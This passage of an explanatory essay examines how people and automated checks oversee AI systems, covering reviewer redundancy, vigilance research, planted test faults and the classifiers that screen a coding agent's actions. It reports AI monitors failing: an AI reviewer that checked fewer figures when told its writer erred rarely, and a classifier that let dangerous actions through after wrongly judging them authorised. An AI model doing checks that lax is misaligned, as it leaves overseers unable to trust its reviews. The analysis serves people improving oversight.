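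Another option is for a single reviewer to refuse actions more readily. If reviewer A loosened the criterion for refusal until they refused 1,419 harmless actions, about 1.6 harmful ones would get through. That is more than with three independent reviewers, but it takes a third of the labour. The advantage of three reviewers shrinks if they tend to miss the same actions, so a company would need at least a rough estimate of how correlated their misses are before deciding whether the extra reviewers are worth paying for.

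### When checking costs more than it saves

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when someone who wants to minimise total time should check an AI system's work at all. Suppose that a piece of work contains a defect with probability q. Checking for V minutes finds an existing defect with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one. Repairing a defect takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later. The expected total is then

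V + qR(1 − e^(−V/κ)) + qc e^(−V/κ)

The first moment of checking is worthwhile only if the expected saving exceeds the time it takes, which happens when q is greater than

q† = κ/(c − R)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which gives a break-even error rate of about 0.85%. Only 0.5% of the agent's 10,000 actions are harmful. If the same costs applied, the rational choice would be to check nothing and accept all 50 harmful actions.

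In the model, when the AI's error rate is above the break-even rate, someone who knows the error rate and checks for the best length of time lets defects through at the rate q†, however reliable the AI is. A better AI reduces the time spent checking, but it doesn't reduce the defects that get through until its error rate falls below q†. Making defects quicker to find does reduce the defects that get through, because it lowers κ. The exact result depends on the assumed detection formula, and Lijo finds that it doesn't hold with other detection curves.

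In this model, when the true error rate is well above the break-even rate, someone who underestimates it tenfold appears to save 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 minutes once the consequences of missed defects are included. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. People also can't safely stop checking just because nothing has gone wrong recently. In the example, it takes 352 audited pieces of work without a defect to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

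#### Rare and severe harms

The rule is much less useful when a few harms are far worse than the rest. Suppose 49 of the 50 harmful actions each take an hour to fix, while the last one wipes a database and takes 1,000 hours. The average repair time is then about 21 hours and the break-even rate is 0.4%, so checking is just worthwhile. Someone who has seen only the one-hour problems would calculate a break-even rate of 10% and stop checking. After 1,000 actions, there is a 90% chance that the database wipe hasn't happened, so most people's experience would wrongly suggest that checking isn't worthwhile.

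Measuring the rate of such a harm is also impractical for most supervisors. To be 95% confident that the harm occurs in fewer than one action in 10,000, they would have to audit about 30,000 actions without finding a case. Even then, the result would apply only if the agent and its work stayed the same.

Some harms shouldn't be converted into minutes in the calculation, because no amount of saved time makes up for a death, and the person who saves the time is often not the one who suffers the harm. For severe harms, it therefore makes more sense to require a minimum hit rate and then find the way to achieve it that uses the fewest resources. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows how far this approach can depart from minimising average cost.

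In one model, an organisation uses an automated checker alongside its staff. The better the checker, the less reason the organisation has to pay for staff to keep practising. With the best checker, it detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With the least informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. If 50 harmful actions all came at the start of an outage, an organisation with the best checker would miss about 39, while one with the least informative checker would miss about 12 or 13. The organisation with the best checker still has lower costs on average.

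These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly skills fade, so they show what could happen rather than what is typical. But Gan and Gan cite an observational study in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies (bowel examinations) done without AI before AI assistance became routine, and in 22.4% afterwards. Loss of practice may explain the drop, but the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

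Staff in the model can partly compensate during an outage by loosening their criterion. Allowing false alarms on 20% of harmless items instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. That could be a reasonable temporary measure, but about half the errors would still get through.

### People and AI systems that miss the same things

An AI checker can miss the same things as a person, even though it doesn't get tired. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians working alone had an error rate of 48% on the questions that the AI got wrong, compared with 29% overall. In THERP's terms, this corresponds to a degree of dependence of about 26%, between moderate and high. Some questions were probably hard for both.

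The same calculation gives about 52% for the physicians' answers after they saw the AI's, so showing people the AI's answer before they decided roughly doubled the dependence. The comparison involves only 92 decisions and one AI system, but it is better evidence about human and AI checkers than a value from THERP. It suggests that recording a person's judgement before showing them the AI's answer would preserve much of the benefit of a second check.

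People and AI systems can also share blind spots because they have the same instructions. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four AI models 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported the dangerous finding in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model.

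The radiologists who overlooked a large breast mass while searching for nodules made a similar omission. Shin didn't measure whether people and models miss the same findings, and newer models may behave differently. But if a hospital asked both a radiologist and a model only about nodules, they would probably miss many of the same findings. In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, a separate AI reviewer given an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding. This suggests asking the second checker a different question from the first.

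AI reviewers can also be too trusting. Lijo asked one to check nine figures in AI-written business briefs against company filings. When told that the AI writer made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true error rate. So the reviewer's misses depended on the error rate it was told as well as on its ability to spot a wrong figure.

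### The two-person rule in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse when given wrong advice despite their training. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act also requires overseers to have suitable competence and training, but it doesn't specify how they should maintain that competence once AI does the routine work.

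Article 14 of the EU AI Act adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data: nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

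Either person can reject a match they think is wrong, so the rule works like letting any reviewer raise an alarm. Two people who judge independently will confirm far fewer false matches than one, but they will also reject more true ones. If each wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, together they will reject almost 10%.

Having the officers check separately therefore matters as much as having two of them. Two officers in different rooms may still make highly dependent judgements if both start from the same photograph and the same system score. Face recognition also tends to produce false matches between people who look alike, which are the matches both officers are most likely to get wrong.

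## Trials of remedies

European law also limits how long people do checks, to keep those checks reliable. Airport screeners should normally examine X-ray images of cabin baggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then review no images for at least ten minutes, according to a regulation quoted in a newsletter from CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening. At a checkpoint, screeners comply by rotating to another position. The rule makes sense if detection gets worse during a longer watch and recovers after a change of activity.

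### Breaks and rotation

Breaks made no difference to X-ray screeners' performance in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (Buser et al., 2020), although Mackworth's clock experiments, in which half an hour's rest restored detection, seem to support a 20-minute limit. The screeners searched simulated X-ray images for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes, and the other worked straight through. Performance did not fall in either group. Sterchi (2023) reports in *Should Security Officers Be Limited to 20 Minutes of X-ray Image Screening?* that the screeners who worked without breaks felt slightly more distressed.

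Researchers then ran a trial with officers who screened real bags remotely. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that some officers kept to 20 minutes, while others could continue for up to 60 minutes but take a break when they chose. CASRA's *News & Newsletter* concludes from the results that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if officers can stop early when their concentration wanes.

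Officers who were still screening after 50 minutes had presumably felt able to continue, so their results can't show that a compulsory hour would be safe for everyone. The arrangement also depends on people noticing when their concentration is failing. People who were short of sleep were bad at noticing their own decline, although rested screeners may be better at it.

Evidence from real work is scarce. The breast-cancer paper counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database but only four in real settings, including the baggage trial and the English breast-screening trial. The other two tested radar operators. One found a decline after 30 or 45 minutes, depending on what the operators were searching for, and the other found none among 16 operators. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* describes the evidence on how long people can work without a break as apparently contradictory,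 perhaps because the jobs differ. The evidence that breaks reduce distress is currently stronger than the evidence that they prevent misses.

Under the 20-minute rule, a screener spends a third of the time away from the images. This wastes little time at a checkpoint, where the screener can do other work, but more in a remote screening room. The baggage trials don't show whether rotating to another task works as well as resting. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating people who supervise AI between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI, which might preserve their skills as well as their attention.

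### Feedback during a watch

In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stay attentive for longer if they know how well they are doing. Students watched characters flash on a screen about once a second and pressed a key for each 0. A sixth of the characters were 0s, and the rest were Ds and backward Ds. After every 90 characters the task paused for ten seconds. One group saw an accuracy score during the pause and the other saw only a countdown, so both groups had the same rest.

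In an 18-minute experiment with 99 students, measured sensitivity fell both without feedback (d = −1.09) and with it (d = −0.40). If individual changes follow a bell curve, about 86% of the students got worse without feedback and about 66% with it. In a nine-minute experiment with 595 students, the change was d = −0.60 without feedback and close to zero with it, partly because the feedback group improved after seeing its first score.

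A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no effect of feedback. These students performed better from the start and scored more than one standard deviation higher on reasoning tests than those in the nine-minute experiment. Robison and colleagues then found that feedback had helped mainly people with lower reasoning scores. However, they looked for this pattern only after the third experiment found no effect, and the universities may have differed in other ways. If the pattern is real, feedback will do little for supervisors who already perform well.

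It isn't clear whether feedback prevented lapses or a true loss of sensitivity, because hit and false-alarm rates alone can't separate the two. In the first two experiments, students who received feedback also drifted less towards a strict criterion.

The benefits of feedback may last after the feedback stops. Robison and colleagues cite a study in which soldiers who had trained with feedback to detect roadside bombs did better on a later test without it, though their performance still declined over time. The main obstacle to using such scores at work is that an employer must know which items contained a signal to calculate them.

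### Monitoring the supervisor's attention

Software could instead monitor people for signs of failing attention. *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, found that the best predictions of vigilance combined facts about the situation with measurements from several sensors. In healthcare, for example, sleep, surroundings, heart rate, skin temperature and eye movements were all useful predictors.

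The thesis also reports a driving-simulator test in which drivers took over from the automation faster after an emergency-style warning than after a less urgent one. But a system can give such a warning only if it recognises the danger, and Uber's software never predicted that the pedestrian in Tempe would cross the car's path.

A driver camera needs to detect only that the driver isn't watching the road, not the hazard itself. Ford's camera system failed to do this in San Antonio because it counted very brief glances at the road as attention. That failure is evidence that the threshold was badly chosen, but it doesn't show how many other crashes the cameras prevented. A proper trial would compare similar drivers with and without monitoring.

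Monitoring supervisors for inattention is likely to produce false alarms. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) report in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* that laboratory systems can estimate mental load with over 90% accuracy, but these systems use body-worn sensors and eye tracking. If a monitor is right 90% of the time, whether or not the supervisor is attentive, and the supervisor is inattentive 5% of the time, about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

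For people who supervise AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues instead propose monitoring behaviour, such as whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour just to score well. For example, a developer who knows that quick approvals look bad can wait ten seconds before approving.

### Planting known targets

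Planting extra targets makes targets less rare and gives the employer items with known answers. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 "probes", extra displays that always contained a T, and showed students where it was after they had answered. With the probes, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms.

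In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. Each letter appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each one. The middle column, calculated from the published design, gives the share of all displays, including probes, that contained a given letter.

| Share of probes with this letter | Share of all displays with this letter | Improvement in detection (d) |
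|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16 (not reliable) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

Students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes. Planting only Ts also made Os a smaller share of what the students saw, so a badly chosen set of planted faults could in principle make people worse at finding other kinds of fault.

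Eye tracking in a third experiment helps to explain this. Probes raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, but students inspected about the same number of items before giving up, roughly 17 out of 24. The probes changed the order in which they looked. For about the first dozen glances, they favoured items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the probes. About 70% of the improvement came from targets they would otherwise never have looked at.

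In a fourth experiment, frequent probes worked even without feedback, so Becker and colleagues conclude that probes work mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback because, without it, a missed probe can't affect how common targets seem. The students were looking for simple letters and almost never raised false alarms. In a harder task, probes might well increase false alarms too.

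#### Planted threats at airports

Many countries already require planted targets in baggage screening, using a system called threat image projection. The X-ray machine inserts an artificial image of a weapon or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger report in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message then shows the screener whether they found or missed it. Another message appears if the screener reports a threat in a bag where the machine planted none.

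Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted a system of planted targets, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. This is the best evidence that planted targets help outside the laboratory. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and the United States keeps its performance data secret, so outsiders can't easily check how much the system helps or which settings work best.

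A high score on planted threats doesn't prove that a screener will find real ones. At the European airport studied in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners found an average of 88% of planted threats. But inserting a threat into an image can leave visible flaws or put the object somewhere it couldn't really be. A screener who learns to spot these flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. The eye-tracking results suggest that frequent planted images might also draw attention towards these flaws.

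Individual scores are also noisy. If a screener with a true hit rate of 88% sees 50 planted threats in a month, the score will usually fall between about 79% and 97%, so a manager who orders retraining after one low score may be responding to bad luck.

#### Planted faults in an AI agent's work

An employer could use the same method on people who supervise AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and responding to misses with a break, a rotation or retraining. Anthropic did something similar in its experiment with paid testers, but changed only the text of the request on the screen, so approving the request never ran a dangerous command.

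Planting faults works much better for measuring misses than for making faults seem common. Suppose a developer handles 10,000 requests, of which 50 are dangerous. Adding 51 planted dangerous commands would double the share of dangerous requests to 1% and measure the developer's miss rate to within about 14 percentage points. That is easily precise enough to distinguish a developer who approves 4% of dangerous commands from one who approves 94%, even though both approve 97% of all requests. But raising the share of dangerous requests to 10%, where Becker and colleagues started, would take more than 1,000 planted commands.

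The planted faults also need to vary. If they all delete files, developers will probably get better at noticing deletions but not stolen passwords. People can only plant kinds of fault they have thought of, so a good score is weak evidence of how a supervisor would handle an unforeseen one.

### Measures that did not help with rare targets

Becker and colleagues list several attempts to make people search more thoroughly that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, the extra misses that come with rare targets. In two studies, an eye tracker showed people which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at, but their searches became no more thorough and the effect stayed as large. Showing half of the items at a time didn't reduce the effect, and forcing people to wait before answering didn't eliminate it. Video-recording people improved their detection in general but didn't reduce the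 effect.

Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target did remove the low-prevalence effect. They often picked the target when there was one, but they also had to pick something when there was none, which at an airport would mean stopping every passenger. A later study therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, and the effect returned.

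Becker and colleagues call the evidence on having two people search inconclusive, while Kunar and colleagues count it among the methods that work. Kunar and colleagues also asked people to sign a pledge to do their best, which reduced misses in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers in mammograms. Emphasising the medical importance of the mammogram task did reduce misses, but the participants had no medical training, so the result may not apply to radiologists, who already know why their work matters.

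### Why feedback helps in some experiments and harms in others

Robison and colleagues found that feedback could help people keep detecting signals, but in experiments on rare targets, feedback makes people more reluctant to report them. The difference probably depends on what people learn from the feedback about how common signals are.

In experiments on rare targets, people usually get feedback after every item, so they learn from a long run of correct "no" answers that targets are rare. This makes them less willing to report a target, and the reluctance can persist after feedback stops. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found that novices who had become more reluctant to call a blood cell cancerous while receiving feedback stayed that way in a later part without it, even though half of the cells were cancerous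 again. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes the same carry-over in a large online study of skin lesions.

The students in Robison and colleagues' study saw only a score for each block, which didn't reveal how many signals there had been. It appeared on screen as "accuracy" but was the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Each block had 15 signals and 75 non-signals, so a miss lowered the score by 6.7 points and a false alarm by 1.3. The students may not have worked out these weights, but they would have seen their score drop sharply after a few misses.

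This kind of score is even more useful when signals are rare. If 20 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a miss loses 49 times as many points as a false alarm, which is the ratio at which a neutral criterion is best. Reviewer A, who misses two dangerous commands, would score 85, and reviewer B, who misses six, would score 69. B looks better when judged by the share of correct decisions, so a company that gives its supervisors that figure will encourage them to approve too much.

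Kunar and colleagues changed people's criterion more directly, by giving them false feedback. After each block, they told some volunteers that most people miss 20% of cancers but that the volunteers themselves were missing about 40%. Compared with a group that received no feedback, these volunteers missed far fewer cancers (d = 1.63) but raised more false alarms (d = 1.29), while their sensitivity did not reliably change. When other volunteers received false reports about both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. Staff who compared their scores would soon discover that the feedback was false, but an employer that plants faults could give them true figures.

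This explanation combines results from different tasks, so it needs a direct test that compares the two kinds of feedback on the same task. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of block feedback on the criterion, but all six estimates came from one publication. For now, it seems sensible to tell supervisors how many planted faults they missed, without confirming every harmless approval. Airport screening already does roughly this, since the messages Hofer and Schwaninger describe don't appear when a screener correctly clears an ordinary bag.

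### Remedies for mental set and automation bias

Better attention won't help a supervisor who is examining the wrong thing or has already accepted the machine's answer. The remedies for these problems, and most remedies for AI agents, have less supporting evidence than breaks or probes.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's | Proposed for AI agents; indirect evidence from medicine |
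| Prompts to consider alternatives | Proposed for AI agents; indirect evidence from chess and radiology |
| A fresh reviewer | Proposed for AI agents; indirect evidence from chess and accidents |
| Fewer and better-chosen approval requests | In use, but with only indirect evidence from usage data |
| Automatic pre-checks | Tested by Anthropic on planted commands and real actions |
| Random forced review | Proposed |

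Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before they see the AI's, so that the AI can't influence it. People can still change their minds afterwards. The physicians in the dermatology experiment answered first, but when the AI was wrong, they abandoned 17 of their 48 correct answers.

The record is more useful if someone else acts on it. If a hospital had sent a second reader every case in which either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both, the reader would have seen 48 of the AI's 92 errors. The physicians ended up with the right answer in only 31 of those 92 cases. This would have required at least 219 extra reviews for 736 decisions, although 171 of them would have given the reader a chance to correct the physician's first answer. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

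Recording a judgement first is harder when there is no diagnosis to write down. Before the agent starts, a developer could list the folders the task should affect, so that a command touching any other folder would stand out.

Another proposal is to interrupt people at important moments with questions such as "What evidence would change your mind?" General questions may not help much. The chess players already believed they were searching for a better move while their eyes kept returning to the familiar one. Telling people what to look for seems to work better, as it did for the radiologists whose instructions covered more than lung nodules. "Which server will this command affect?" is therefore probably a better prompt than "Are you sure?" But if any question appears a hundred times a day, people are likely to start dismissing it without reading it.

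A new reviewer has no earlier conclusion to defend, but may reach the same conclusion as the first for the same reason. Each new officer on the Royal Majesty consulted the same faulty display, and the 11 Candidate Masters made the same mistake without speaking to each other. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they start from different information or answer a different question. Mitchell and colleagues add that the reviewer shouldn't benefit from approval of the work.

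### Approval requests and automatic checks for AI agents

Many approval requests don't need a person. Anthropic lets its coding agent edit files inside the project and take actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, without approval. An AI classifier checks the remaining actions in two stages. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. This gives the classifier some of the independence that the Royal Majesty's officers lacked.

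The classifier's first stage is quick and blocks readily. It blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons about whatever the first has blocked. Together, the two stages blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% figure comes from just 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action.

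Anthropic compared a later version of the check with its 1,053 testers on the same planted commands. The check blocked 937 and the testers refused 143. Of the 116 commands that the check allowed, the testers refused only six. Adding human approval to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. In THERP's terms, the degree of dependence was about 62%, but this estimate is rough because it is based on six refusals. The commands that the check allowed may have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

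It may be better to have people review only the actions that the check blocks. If 50 of an agent's 10,000 actions are harmful, the two-stage check would block about 41 of them and 40 harmless ones. The supervisor would then see about 81 requests instead of 10,000, and about half would be harmful. This should reduce both fatigue and the low-prevalence effect, although no trial has compared the two arrangements. The other eight or nine harmful actions would run unreviewed, and Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for important production systems.

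Mitchell and colleagues also propose batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together. People may pay more attention to larger decisions, which could be one reason Anthropic's users reject far more plans than individual requests. But batch review comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, which seem to be rare, so an agent should still ask before taking one.

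When a check handles most of the work, people lose practice and may stop questioning it. Conklin and colleagues propose a system for submarine crews that hides low-value security alerts when the crew is busy. It would estimate how busy they are from the submarine's data, such as its depth and the number of vessels nearby. Because they recognise that hiding alerts could lead operators to approve the rest without thinking, the system would also record everything it handled and regularly force people to review a sample. They have not tested the system, and they describe the link between the submarine's data and the quality of human review as a hypothesis.

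Random review alone would catch very little. In the example with 10,000 actions, fewer than one in a thousand of the actions the check allows would be harmful. A supervisor who reviewed a random 5% of the allowed actions would read about 500, with a 65% chance that none was harmful. After a few months, the supervisor would probably expect to find nothing. Planting faults in the sample would give the supervisor something to find and show the company whether they were still looking.
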